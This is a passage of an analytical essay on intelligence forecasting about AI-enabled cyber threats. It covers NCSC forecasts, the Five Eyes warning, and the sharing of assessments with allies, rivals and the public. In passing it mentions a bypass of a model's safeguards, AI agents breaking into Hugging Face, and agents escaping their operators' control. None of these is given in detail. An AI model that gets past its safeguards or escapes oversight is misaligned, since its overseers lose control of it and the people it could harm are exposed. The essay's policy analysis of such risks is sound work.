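| Critical systems become more vulnerable if defences lag or do not change | Realistic possibility | Only if someone first establishes whether defences lagged | Unclear |
| Some systems keep pace with AI-enabled threats and many do not | Almost certain | Hardly, since it is nearly always true | True, but uninformative |

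Five of the seven probability terms in the paper's key judgements are "almost certainly". Most of those judgements, like the one in the last row of the table, are hard to imagine being false. One is that insufficient cyber security will give attackers more opportunities to misuse AI. Under PHIA's standards, published six weeks before the paper, judgements should be ones that evidence could prove wrong, and should not be truisms. Statements like the one about cyber security may be useful advice for companies that neglect security, but they should not count towards a forecasting record.

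The NCSC seems to have been right about the direction of change but too cautious about its speed. It correctly expected attackers to keep relying mainly on familiar methods. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began in one of four ordinary ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts. A forecast of 30% was still a serious warning, and an organisation that took "unlikely" as a reason to do nothing misread it.

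### Has the NCSC changed its mind?

The NCSC's descriptions of AI have become much more dramatic. In an NCSC statement when the first paper came out in January 2024, Lindy Cameron, then the agency's chief executive, called the use of AI in cyber attacks "evolutionary not revolutionary". In early December 2026, the agency published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

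The NCSC's view of what attackers want has changed less. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the agency's annual review, judged that AI was unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Horne likewise said the danger came from old weaknesses that AI can now find, not from new ways to attack.

A successor to the 2025 paper, published in November 2026, extends the projections to 2028. The annual review from the same month includes the judgement that by 2028 a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure is highly likely to involve AI-powered malware. This judgement is easier to check than most of the earlier forecasts because it specifies an act, a target and a date. Investigators would still have to agree on what makes malware "AI-powered" and be able to recognise it after an attack.

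Comparing forecasts over time is difficult because the NCSC keeps changing the question. In June 2026 it judged that by 2028 attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. By November its headline judgement was that a single ransomware attack was "highly likely". Much less has to happen for the second forecast to come true, so the stronger wording does not necessarily mean that the NCSC had become more alarmed. If it answered the same few questions in every edition, readers could see how its estimates changed.

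The agency has also been inconsistent about whether AI favours attackers or defenders. Dave Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, argued in September that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders, so attacks would probably grow. In the annual review, the NCSC wrote that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", provided they invest and adopt AI carefully. The two views are compatible if Chismon was describing the near future and the review a longer period, but readers have to guess whether that was the intent. By November, Martin reported, software makers were repairing flaws at a record rate and experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, so the question remained unsettled.

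British and American standards require analysts to explain how a new judgement differs from an earlier one. In January 2024 the NCSC expected AI to help attackers mainly with social engineering (tricking people into giving away access). By May 2025 it considered finding and exploiting software flaws more important. The revision was substantial and well judged, but the NCSC wrote only that the new paper "builds on" the old one, so readers had to compare the two to notice the change.

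### What should trigger a revision

Sixteen months passed between the NCSC's first two papers and another eighteen before the third. During the longer interval Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, Mythos Preview appeared and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The NCSC gave its newer views in speeches and blog posts, but someone who found the May 2025 paper in August 2026 could have taken it as current. Analysts can prevent this by deciding, when they publish a judgement, what would make them reopen it:

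- A stated assumption fails. In 2024 the NCSC assumed that there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI and advised keeping this under review. That was good practice, but it needed a test for what would count as a breakthrough.
- An indicator crosses its threshold. For the automation forecast, one threshold could be a model completing an attack on a defended test network in five of ten attempts, and another could be a confirmed hostile break-in in which nobody gave the AI instructions after the start.
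- New evidence moves the estimate into another band of the yardstick, or past the point at which the customer would act differently.
- A source behind a key judgement turns out to be unreliable, or to have repeated what another source said.
- The review date arrives. For judgements about frontier models, every six months seems reasonable, even if the review only confirms that nothing important has changed.

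A little evidence can be enough to change a term on the yardstick. An estimate of 30% means odds of 3 to 7. If a new event is twice as likely when full automation is coming as when it is not, the odds become 6 to 7 and the probability rises to 46%, which changes the term from "unlikely" to "realistic possibility". If the event is three times as likely, the probability rises to 56%, or "likely". The disclosure of November 2025 may well have been about that strong as evidence, which would have justified at least a short note to customers.

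Revising too often also causes problems. If an estimate moves between 34% and 41% every month, the official term will keep changing and customers will stop paying attention. Analysts can record small changes internally and reissue the paper only when the estimate has clearly left its band or the customer's decision depends on the change. They should keep the old judgement on file with its original date and probability. Otherwise a service could replace each forecast shortly before it proved wrong, and its record would make its warnings look much more accurate than they were.

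## Whether to share assessments with allies

An assessment written for one country may be just as useful to its allies. Hospitals in Britain, Canada and Australia, for example, often run the same software. But sharing an assessment can expose a source, break a promise to the company that supplied the evidence, or spread an error to every government that receives it. A service can usually share part of an assessment, and it can give some allies more than others.

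### What services share, and under what rules

A service can offer an ally several kinds of material:

- Raw reports, such as an intercepted message or an informant's account, let the ally judge the evidence for itself but may reveal where it came from.
- Test results show what one version of a model did in one test. The developer may have supplied the model on condition that the results stay private.
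- Methods, such as a test's tasks and software, let the ally repeat the test.
- Finished judgements give the ally's ministers a conclusion to act on but little means of checking it.
- Sanitised versions leave out details that could reveal sources or methods. They can go to the most readers, but they contain the least evidence.

*Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners* (Byman, 2025) draws on more than 35 interviews with American and allied officials and experts. One former official stressed that raw intelligence is valuable because it lets agencies check one another's work.

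Under originator control, a recipient may not pass intelligence on without the consent of the service that supplied it. Services call the international version the third-party rule. If Germany gives Britain a report, Britain may not give it to Australia, or use it in a paper that Australians will read, until Germany agrees. Few services would share their best material without such a promise. But an assessment that draws on reports from four partners needs four consents, so the most cautious partner decides who may see it. A paper on AI may also need the consent of the company whose model the government tested.

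Release markings show who may see a document. On American papers, NOFORN bars release to any foreign government, while "REL TO" is followed by a list of the countries that may receive the paper. Byman found that US officers often default to NOFORN even when the information would not reveal a highly sensitive source. These officers risk harsh penalties for a mistaken release and have little incentive to share. One American network now offers "releasable to Japan" in a drop-down menu, which makes sharing with Tokyo much quicker.

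Writing a sanitised version of an assessment alongside the full one saves time later, but the sanitised version can leave out something the ally needs. Suppose an informant in a foreign laboratory reports that the laboratory will release a powerful hacking model in March, and the sanitised version mentions only "a foreign developer". A health ministry can still prepare, but an allied service with its own informant in that laboratory cannot tell whether the two informants are the same person.

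### The channels

Most sharing is between two countries, because every extra reader makes a leak more likely. The main exception is the Five Eyes, which grew out of British and American cooperation in the Second World War. Its members exchange intercepted communications and finished assessments, and divide coverage of the world to avoid duplicating work. A senior British official observed that customers in London and Washington seldom know which country produced a given signals report. This shows how much the services trust each other, but also makes it hard for readers to count independent sources.

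Larger groups usually share less intelligence. Byman cites the scholar Jennifer Sims, who argues that the least trusted member generally determines the quality of what a group shares. The United States has set up a Framework Intelligence Group to release Secret-level material to 14 countries: the Five Eyes, eight European states and Japan. NATO goes further and produces agreed intelligence estimates. All 32 allies must accept the text, which gives a judgement political weight but tends to make it broad.

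In the EU, by contrast, civilian and military intelligence staffs have since 2020 prepared a joint threat analysis from what the member states' services send them, and governments do not negotiate the wording. That should allow sharper judgements, although no government has to accept them. The European Commission is also trying to make better use of information that member states and EU institutions already hold, according to Just Security.

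Government institutes that test AI models have their own channel. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) in December 2025. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reports that Britain became its coordinator at the same time. AISI lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network works on how to test models, which can help members interpret test scores the same way, but it is not a channel for secret reports about what hostile states or criminals intend.

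Ministers from the Five Eyes countries met in Sydney in August 2026 and considered which characteristics of an AI model might call for extra government scrutiny, according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026). They also shared lessons from national exercises and promised to work with industry on timely access to frontier models. Their communiqué does not list the characteristics or the lessons.

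### The Five Eyes statement of 22 June 2026

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies had already published a joint warning that summer, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a three-page statement for business leaders. The heads of the Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber security centres signed it, as did Nick Andersen, acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and David Imbordino, who runs the NSA's cyber security directorate. Nobody signed for the bodies that write all-source assessments, such as the US National Intelligence Council or Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation.

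The agencies anticipated that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform cyber attack and defence. They added, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

The warning does not make clear what would happen within months. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took it to mean that the public would have broad access to advanced hacking capabilities within the year. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, told CyberScoop that the warning underscored how close China was to matching American models. The most literal reading is that AI would transform cyber operations themselves.

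The agencies were about right on CyberScoop's reading. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and by November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performs comparably. Nobody can judge whether the agencies were right on the literal reading without first agreeing on what counts as a fundamental transformation. "Months" also has no upper limit, so it could mean as many as 23 months or more.

The statement contains no term from any probability yardstick. "Anticipated" might mean 60% or 95%. The agencies gave no confidence rating and cited no tests or incidents. CyberScoop noted that they also did not refer to secret sources. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the signatories, had used its yardstick throughout its own paper on AI a year earlier, so the joint statement was less precise than that paper. One reason may be that allies' yardsticks differ, so the agencies would have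 had to agree on a definition for any shared term. They were also trying to persuade company boards to act, and may have thought percentages would distract the boards.

The agencies could have kept the urgency and still made a judgement that readers could check. An invented example is: "It is likely (55% to 75%) that by June 2027 anyone will be able to download a model that matches today's best on a named hacking test. We have moderate confidence because downloadable models have recently trailed the best models by four to seven months." If the agencies disagreed, they could have printed the range of their estimates.

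Joint publication gave a bank operating in all five countries one set of advice instead of five, and made the warning harder to dismiss as one government's politics. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre is small, but the NSA signed the warning too. The centre added a local message in its *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), telling organisations to prepare for a significant increase in vulnerabilities and incidents.

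But readers cannot tell whether the six agencies reached the same view separately or five accepted the sixth's, or which agency had the most doubts. For many readers this did little harm, because the advice was sensible at almost any probability: reduce exposure to the internet, install updates faster, replace unsupported systems, restrict access and rehearse for a break-in. The agencies acknowledged that none of it was new. The missing probabilities matter more to a board deciding whether to spend millions replacing its computers two years early.

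### What allies gain

Even small services know things that large ones do not. Estonia's service has many Russian speakers, and some American allies have embassies in countries where US officials cannot work. On AI, a service in a chip-making country might be the first to notice an unusual order. Sharing is less useful when every service reads the same company reports and test results, as often happens with AI.

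Sharing can also bring earlier warning. A gang that breaks into a hospital in Melbourne may try one in Manchester days later. The warning helps only if it reaches somebody who understands its importance. According to the House Intelligence Committee, some agencies did not have reports of an army major's contacts with a known terrorist before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. Better sharing might have helped there, but it probably would not have helped with the airliner plot that December, because analysts already had the information.

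Many governments cannot test the most powerful models. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 only after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. An ally's results may be the best evidence such a government can get, but they are a poor substitute for access to the model because they cannot show which flaws it would find in the government's own software.

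Finally, allies can act together. If one country tells its hospitals to fix a flaw, the advice may show criminals where to look in the other four, so it makes sense for all five to issue it on the same day. But agreeing on the text takes time, and a government that waits for four partners may publish after the attack. Allies can limit the delay by deciding in advance which kinds of warning any of them may issue alone.

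### What can go wrong

The most familiar danger is a leak. If each service had a 2% chance of leaking a certain paper in a year (an invented figure), and leaks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with five holders and 48% with 32. In practice the chances differ, and one badly penetrated service can pose more risk than all the others combined. Byman notes that every Five Eyes country has had serious lapses.

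Leaks had only short-lived effects on cooperation in almost all the cases Byman reviewed, including Edward Snowden's disclosures of 2013. But China and Russia are much better at penetrating foreign services than the jihadist groups that were the main subject of intelligence sharing after 2001. Many assessments of AI are about China, so sharing them is probably riskier than sharing counterterrorism intelligence was. To limit what any one leak can reveal, services usually give the full paper to a few trusted partners and a sanitised version to everyone else.

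AI companies may also stop cooperating if governments share their secrets with allies. Most have no legal duty to show an unreleased model to a foreign institute, or even to their own country's. A government can reduce this risk by agreeing with the developer before testing starts on which results it may share, with which allies, and when. It might share only a score before the model's release and the full report afterwards.

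Some officials worry that sharing assessments could lose them a technical lead. Someone could use a leaked method for drawing dangerous abilities out of a model to misuse it, and a competitor could learn from detailed results which research is worth pursuing. These risks are a good reason to protect methods and details, but they hardly apply to a finished judgement. A rival who learns that a model completed a simulated attack in three of ten attempts does not learn how to build the model.

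Dependence on an ally's intelligence is harder to avoid. A 2017 report found that the United States supplied 90% of the intelligence that Australia received through the Five Eyes. South Korea depended on Washington for about 85% of its intercepts and satellite imagery of North Korea, according to a 2016 study. Some South Korean analysts suspect that Washington shares mainly what supports its preferred policy, and they have few ways to check. That concern contributed to Seoul's decision to develop its own interception capability.

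Few allies could afford to duplicate American intelligence collection. A senior British official told Byman that the US intelligence budget was larger than Britain's spending on defence, foreign affairs, aid and intelligence combined. But an ally with access to an AI model can repeat a test on it for far less than the cost of launching a satellite.

### A framework for the AI institutes

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way for the British and American AI safety institutes to decide what to share with the international network. An institute first asks whether sharing the information would build trust, increase other institutes' capacity or foster consensus. If so, it then asks whether the information is sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security.

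If the answer to both questions is clearly no, the institute should share by default. A clear yes to either is a strong reason not to give the information to the whole network. If the answers are uncertain, the institute should decide case by case. Thurnherr sorts the main kinds of information as follows.

| Decision | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons from running an institute, standards for testing and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
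| Decide case by case | Preliminary research, detailed test methods, test results after a model's release, risk estimates and capability forecasts |
| Keep from the network, but perhaps share with a trusted ally | Test results and model access before release, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, model weights and other trade secrets |

Most intelligence assessments of AI would fall into the middle row, with the risk estimates and forecasts. Thurnherr worries that an estimate of how a model could be misused might encourage a malicious reader to try to obtain the model. That is plausible for a detailed account of one route to a weapon, but much less so for a general judgement, such as that AI will probably make ransomware attacks more frequent, because criminals already know this.

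The ratings are Thurnherr's own judgements, and the categories are broad. "Risk estimates", for example, includes forecasts about both fraud and pathogens, which a government would want to treat very differently. Thurnherr also expected some of the underlying conditions to be temporary, including Britain and America's information advantage. That advantage has already shrunk for downloadable models, since any institute in the network can now test Kimi K3.1 Pro without asking permission.

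### Does pooling make assessments more accurate?

Averaging five services' estimates improves accuracy only to the extent that the services make different mistakes. Suppose each service estimates the chance of a certain AI-enabled attack, with an error whose standard deviation (a measure of its typical size) is 10 percentage points. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the average's error is 10/√5, or about 4.5 points.

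If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, meaning that the services tend to be too high or too low together, the error of the average is 10 × √((1 + 4 × 0.6)/5), or about 8.2 points. Adding more services would barely reduce it, since even a thousand with the same correlation would leave an error of about 7.7 points. Two services with independent errors would do better, at about 7.1 points.

A minister who assumes that the five services are independent will also be too confident, expecting their average to be within about 9 points of the truth 95% of the time. With a correlation of 0.6, the correct margin is about 16 points.

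Allied services' estimates of AI threats are likely to be highly correlated because the services rely on many of the same company reports and public tests, and much of their secret reporting comes from the United States. If a popular test exaggerates what a model can do in a real network, all five estimates will probably be too high, and readers are likely to mistake the error for a finding because the estimates agree.

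Sharing evidence can make each service's estimate more accurate but the average of their estimates less accurate. In an invented example, five services start with errors of 10 points and a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, so their average has an error of 6 points. After they exchange all their evidence and drafts, each service's error falls to 8 points, but the correlation rises to 0.9 because they all reason from the same material. The error of the average rises to about 7.7 points. Sharing therefore helps a country that relied only on its own service but hurts one that already averaged all five.

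Allies can get most of both benefits by working like an expert elicitation panel. Each ally would make a private estimate before and after they exchange evidence, and they would keep both sets of estimates. If the first estimates were far apart, the customer could see that the later agreement came from discussion. Some duplicated testing is also worth paying for. Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture" if institutes share so much that nobody repeats anyone else's work.

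### Curveball

The most damaging modern example of false confirmation began with an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and whom German intelligence code-named Curveball. He said Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. German intelligence passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The Germans did not let American intelligence officers question him about his claims.

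In October 2002, US intelligence agencies stated in a formal estimate that Iraq had mobile facilities for producing biological agents. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, repeated the claim to the UN Security Council the following February and cited four human sources. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the claim had rested almost entirely on one of them, Curveball. The DIA had identified another, a defector, as a fabricator in May 2002 but had not recalled his report.

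British intelligence had also received Curveball's story. British and American papers both described mobile laboratories, and both services were relying heavily on one man in Germany, but a reader could have thought that they had found the same thing separately. CIA officers first questioned him in March 2004, a year after the invasion of Iraq, and the agency withdrew his reports that May. In 2011 he told the Guardian that he had made the story up.

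The services' mistake was sharing too little of what mattered, rather than sharing at all. British officers told the CIA in 2002 that some of Curveball's behaviour was typical of fabricators, though they still thought much of his account was true. The commission also found that a German representative had privately warned a senior CIA officer that autumn, although the agency's leaders later disputed how far the warning had gone. Curveball's claims reached the Security Council without these doubts.

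A service can reduce this danger without naming its source. It can give each source a permanent code that appears on every report, so that a reader who finds the same code in British and American papers counts one source instead of two. It can also send any doubts about the source to everyone who received the original report. For AI evidence, it can state the exact model version, the test, the date and who ran it, so that an allied analyst can see when three papers describe the same ten attempts.

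The Iraq error still affects how allies see American intelligence. Byman reports that some Australian analysts fear losing their autonomy and cite their government's decision to join the war on the basis of incorrect US intelligence.

### The export restrictions of June 2026

Allies can check an American judgement about a closed American model only if they can use the model. For part of June 2026, they could not use two of the most capable ones, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for every customer to comply.

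The order did not detail the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration of the technique finding a few minor, already known flaws, and it said that other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, but CyberScoop also reported that older models and Chinese models could do what had alarmed officials.

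Export controls are poorly suited to containing a dangerous capability that has escaped its safeguards. A government that believes this has happened has reason to act quickly, and the controls were already available. But American criminals can use a bypass as easily as foreign ones, and the order excluded allied defenders who could have used the models to repair their systems. Lawfare reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities, which makes the security argument harder to accept.

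Allied status did not protect countries from the suspension. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. When Downing Street asked for an exemption, a source said the request had "zero chance", according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. On the tenth day of the suspension, the Five Eyes agencies published their statement urging leaders everywhere to use AI for defence.

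On 26 June the government allowed a list of trusted partners, all American, to use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

The suspension lasted less than three weeks, so the direct harm was probably modest, but it may have a larger effect on how allies plan. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quotes Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, as saying "It is never a good idea to have one option". A White House spokesman replied that the administration was balancing innovation with security concerns that affected allies too. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* predicts that such restrictions will strengthen the push for "AI sovereignty" and make other countries rely more on downloadable models, many of them Chinese. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models would be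 an attractive back-up for some purposes, but he thought no country was close enough to the United States in chips or data centres to make Washington reconsider.

Access remained uneven after the controls ended. Anthropic let American bodies, but not the British institute, test Mythos 5.1 before releasing it on 1 September, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials were concerned about a wider protectionist shift. The episode is weak evidence of such a shift, because the company's reasons are not public and OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra a week earlier.

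A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Even a promise of 30 days' notice before a cut-off would help an intelligence service, because its analysts could finish the tests that a judgement depends on.

### Limits on intelligence sharing in 2025 and 2026

Allies have also restricted the exchange of ordinary intelligence. On 20 July 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, marked all intelligence on the Russia–Ukraine peace talks NOFORN, which barred sharing it even with the other Five Eyes members. Meduza's *U.S. stops sharing intelligence on Russia–Ukraine talks with Five Eyes allies* (2025), citing CBS News, reports that the order did not cover operational military intelligence for Ukraine's defence.

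Other countries then held back information from Washington. The Netherlands announced in October 2025 that it was reducing what it shared, according to Grey Dynamics' *Dutch Reduction of Intel Sharing with U.S.* Late that year, Britain and Canada reportedly stopped sharing intelligence on drug boats in the Caribbean because they believed American strikes on the boats broke international law. An ally that supplies a boat's position may share legal responsibility for a strike on it. The same problem could arise if a partner used a shared report on a foreign AI laboratory to choose targets for an attack.

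The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) connects these episodes with a wider move towards autonomy. Sweden is creating a civilian foreign intelligence agency and Japan a central intelligence body. Both countries have reasons besides doubts about Washington, including the war in Ukraine and years of foreign espionage.

The reports, most of which come from unnamed officials, describe restrictions on particular subjects, and none concerns assessments of AI. Past disputes also suggest that routine exchange is resilient. When the United States suspended its treaty obligations to New Zealand in the 1980s, high-level intelligence exchanges stopped, but officials kept sharing reports and discussing what to collect, according to FIIA's *Transatlantic intelligence ties remain strong*. The exchange of AI assessments might not be as resilient, because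 they are closer to politics and trade than routine reports on ship movements are. A government that regards frontier models as a national asset may see an ally's request for test results as a commercial question.

Some Australian experts want their government to conduct a classified audit of its dependence on Washington. For AI, analysts could check whether they could have reached each key judgement without American reports, test results and models. If not, they could test a comparable downloadable model themselves or look for evidence from another ally. If neither is possible, they should disclose the dependence in the statement that accompanies their confidence rating.

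## Whether to share assessments with rivals or the public

A service that gives an assessment to an ally can attach conditions, and can stop sharing if the ally breaks them. It has far less leverage over a rival, meaning a state it also spies on, and none over the public. Rivals can read anything a government publishes, but a government can also warn a rival privately, as Moscow and Washington have done.

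### Reasons to tell a rival

Some threats endanger rival countries alike. Terrorists who used AI to make a contagious pathogen would endanger both China and the United States, and a gang can use the same downloadable model to attack hospitals in either country. AI agents outside human control could also cross borders. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the UN's scientific panel on AI suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

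Two countries can face the same danger but be unequally exposed to it. If a software flaw affects 40,000 British computers and 2,000 Chinese ones (invented figures), Chinese intelligence may prefer to exploit it rather than help fix it. Analysts should check how exposed the rival is before assuming it has the same interest in a solution.

A second argument for sharing is that secrecy encourages planning for the worst case. Around 1960, many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs later showed it had only a handful. Similarly, an AI developer that wrongly believes a foreign competitor is two months behind may cut short safety tests it would have finished if it had known the gap was a year.

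However, an accurate assessment calms a rival only if the truth is reassuring. A government that learns it is a year behind may hurry, or try harder to steal the leading model. A rival may also doubt a reassuring message, since a country with a secret programme would send the same one.

A third reason to share is that governments cannot easily limit a danger together if they disagree about what it is or who is causing it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI systems much smarter than people. Intelligence agencies would help locate AI chips, and each party would want assurance that the others had no secret projects. The proposal, from a research institute that considers extinction a serious possibility, concedes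 that verification could leak sensitive information and that the political will does not yet exist.

More modest cooperation needs much less agreement. Two governments can promise to call each other when an AI agent escapes its operators' control, even if one puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and the other at 10%. They would have to share facts about particular incidents, but could keep their assessments to themselves.

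### Reasons to keep an assessment from a rival

Even a short judgement can expose a source. If an American paper states that a Chinese laboratory will probably release a model in March, the laboratory's security staff will ask who knew the date. Omissions can also reveal information. If a paper discusses five of a country's six leading laboratories, staff at the sixth may infer that nobody is watching them. These risks are smaller for many judgements about AI than for judgements about missiles, because analysts can often base the AI judgements on tests of models that anyone can download. A service can also publish a sanitised version of its assessment, or wait until many people know the secret.

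An assessment might also teach a reader how to cause the harm it describes. A service can share the finding without the method, as it can with allies, but even the finding may encourage someone to keep trying.

Rivals may also dismiss a warning as self-serving. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is American companies' lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese officials who received an American warning about a Chinese model could reasonably suspect a commercial motive.

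Suppose, with invented numbers, that those officials see a 10% chance that the model can disable a power grid. They think Washington would issue its warning 90% of the time if the claim were true and 60% if it were false. The warning should raise their estimate only to about 14%. Now suppose Washington instead supplied a test that would succeed 90% of the time if the claim were true and 5% if it were false. A success would raise the estimate to 67%. But the most persuasive disclosures can also be the most dangerous, because a test that convincing might show how to attack a grid.

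Finally, a rival could use an assessment to gain a lead. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials argue talks on AI safety give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing can hope to learn the same about Washington. As with leaks from allies, detailed results are more dangerous to reveal than a total score.

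### The Soviet warning of 1977

On 6 August 1977, the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. A Soviet satellite had photographed the site, which American analysts had apparently missed. American satellite pictures confirmed the report, and the United States joined Britain, France and West Germany in pressuring South Africa. On 23 August President Carter announced that South Africa had promised not to test. The country abandoned the preparations but continued its nuclear programme, and built six nuclear weapons that it later dismantled.

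Moscow had an obvious interest in embarrassing the West over its ties to South Africa, and it publicised the accusation within days. Washington could still act on the warning because it could check it. The warning also revealed little about Soviet capabilities, since everyone knew that Moscow had photographic satellites, and neither superpower had to admit a weakness of its own.

The closest AI equivalent would be a warning about what a third party could do with a downloadable model, because the recipient could run its own tests on the model. The analogy is much weaker for a closed model in a rival's laboratory. It also fails for the diplomacy that follows a warning. Digging a test shaft takes months and satellites can watch the work, so there was time to negotiate. But someone can copy a model's weights in hours, and no promise from one owner will remove the other copies.

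### Terrorist warnings to Iran and Russia

American agencies generally have a duty to warn the intended victims of a planned killing, whatever their nationality. In January 2024 the Afghan branch of Islamic State bombed a memorial ceremony in Kerman, Iran, killing more than 80 people. US officials later said they had privately warned Tehran before the attack, in enough detail for the warning to be useful. It is not publicly known why Iran failed to prevent the attack.

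On 7 March 2024, the US embassy in Moscow publicly warned that extremists planned to attack large gatherings, including concerts, and told Americans to avoid crowds for 48 hours. US officials also warned Russia privately and, according to the Washington Post, named Crocus City Hall as a potential target. On 19 March Vladimir Putin dismissed the Western warnings as blackmail. Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at the hall.

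Russia's security service said the information had been too general. The New York Times reported that the Americans had held some of it back for fear of exposing their sources. The 48-hour window may also have done harm, because people tend to relax once a deadline has passed.

In December 2017, Putin thanked President Trump for a CIA warning that the Kremlin said had helped prevent a bombing in St Petersburg. Relations were far worse by 2024, which may explain why Moscow responded differently to that year's warning, but two cases are too few to be sure.

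Warning a rival can be right even if it will probably ignore the message. If the rival has a one in ten chance of acting, and acting would save 100 lives, the warning saves ten lives on average. That is a strong reason to send it if the sanitised version exposes no source.

The same reasoning applies to a specific AI-enabled plot, such as a named group using a model to plan an attack on a city's water supply. It applies much less to a forecast that unknown groups may become more capable by 2028, because the recipient cannot respond by guarding a particular building and can more easily suspect the sender's motives.

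### Intelligence for nuclear inspectors

Governments can also give intelligence to an international body, which can check it without passing it to every member. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson studied this arrangement in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019). Governments often want to reveal that another state is breaking the rules, but hesitate because the evidence could expose their sources and methods. Disclosure is safer when they can give the evidence to a body that can keep it secret.

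Carnegie and Carson's main case is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme, and the agency became more willing to use intelligence from member states. Carnegie and Carson found that better protection of secrets led to more intelligence sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities. They also warned that the arrangement gives the best-informed states subtle influence over the agency.

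In February 1993, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) saw American satellite pictures that suggested North Korea was hiding nuclear waste sites. The agency demanded an inspection, but North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The intelligence helped the agency make its case but did not make North Korea comply. An independent body can also catch a sender's mistakes. In 2003, the IAEA found that documents the United States had given it about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were forgeries.

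AI has no comparable inspectorate. The international network of AI institutes has no power to enter a laboratory and no treaty to enforce. A future inspectorate could compare intelligence about large data centres with what its inspectors saw, much as Scher and colleagues propose. Checking a report of stolen weights would be harder, because a file on a disk leaves nothing like the uranium particles that nuclear inspectors can collect.

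### The warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

From late 2021, the American and British governments released an unusual amount of intelligence about Russia's plans for Ukraine. In December, US officials disclosed that Russia was planning for an offensive with as many as 175,000 troops. In January, Britain named a Ukrainian politician and said Russia was considering him as a puppet leader. In February, the US said Russia had planned to film a fake attack as a pretext for war. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022.

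The disclosures did not prevent the invasion. They probably made Russia's pretexts less believable and helped allies agree on sanctions quickly, though nobody can know what would have happened without them. French and German officials had doubted that Russia would launch a full invasion, and the false intelligence about Iraq's weapons had made American claims harder to accept. The accurate forecast of Russia's plan restored some trust, but US officials misjudged how the invasion would turn out. They feared that Kyiv would fall within days.

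Washington had also tried to enlist China, a rival. According to the New York Times, US officials met Chinese officials about half a dozen times over three months, showed them intelligence on the troop build-up and asked them to urge Russia not to invade. China declined, and the Americans then learned that Beijing had passed information to Moscow. A service should therefore assume that whatever it gives a rival will also reach the rival's partners.

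Public warnings can hurt the people they are meant to protect. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained before Russia's 2022 invasion that public warnings were causing panic. He later said that if he had told Ukrainians everything he had heard, the economy would have lost $7 billion a month from October 2021.

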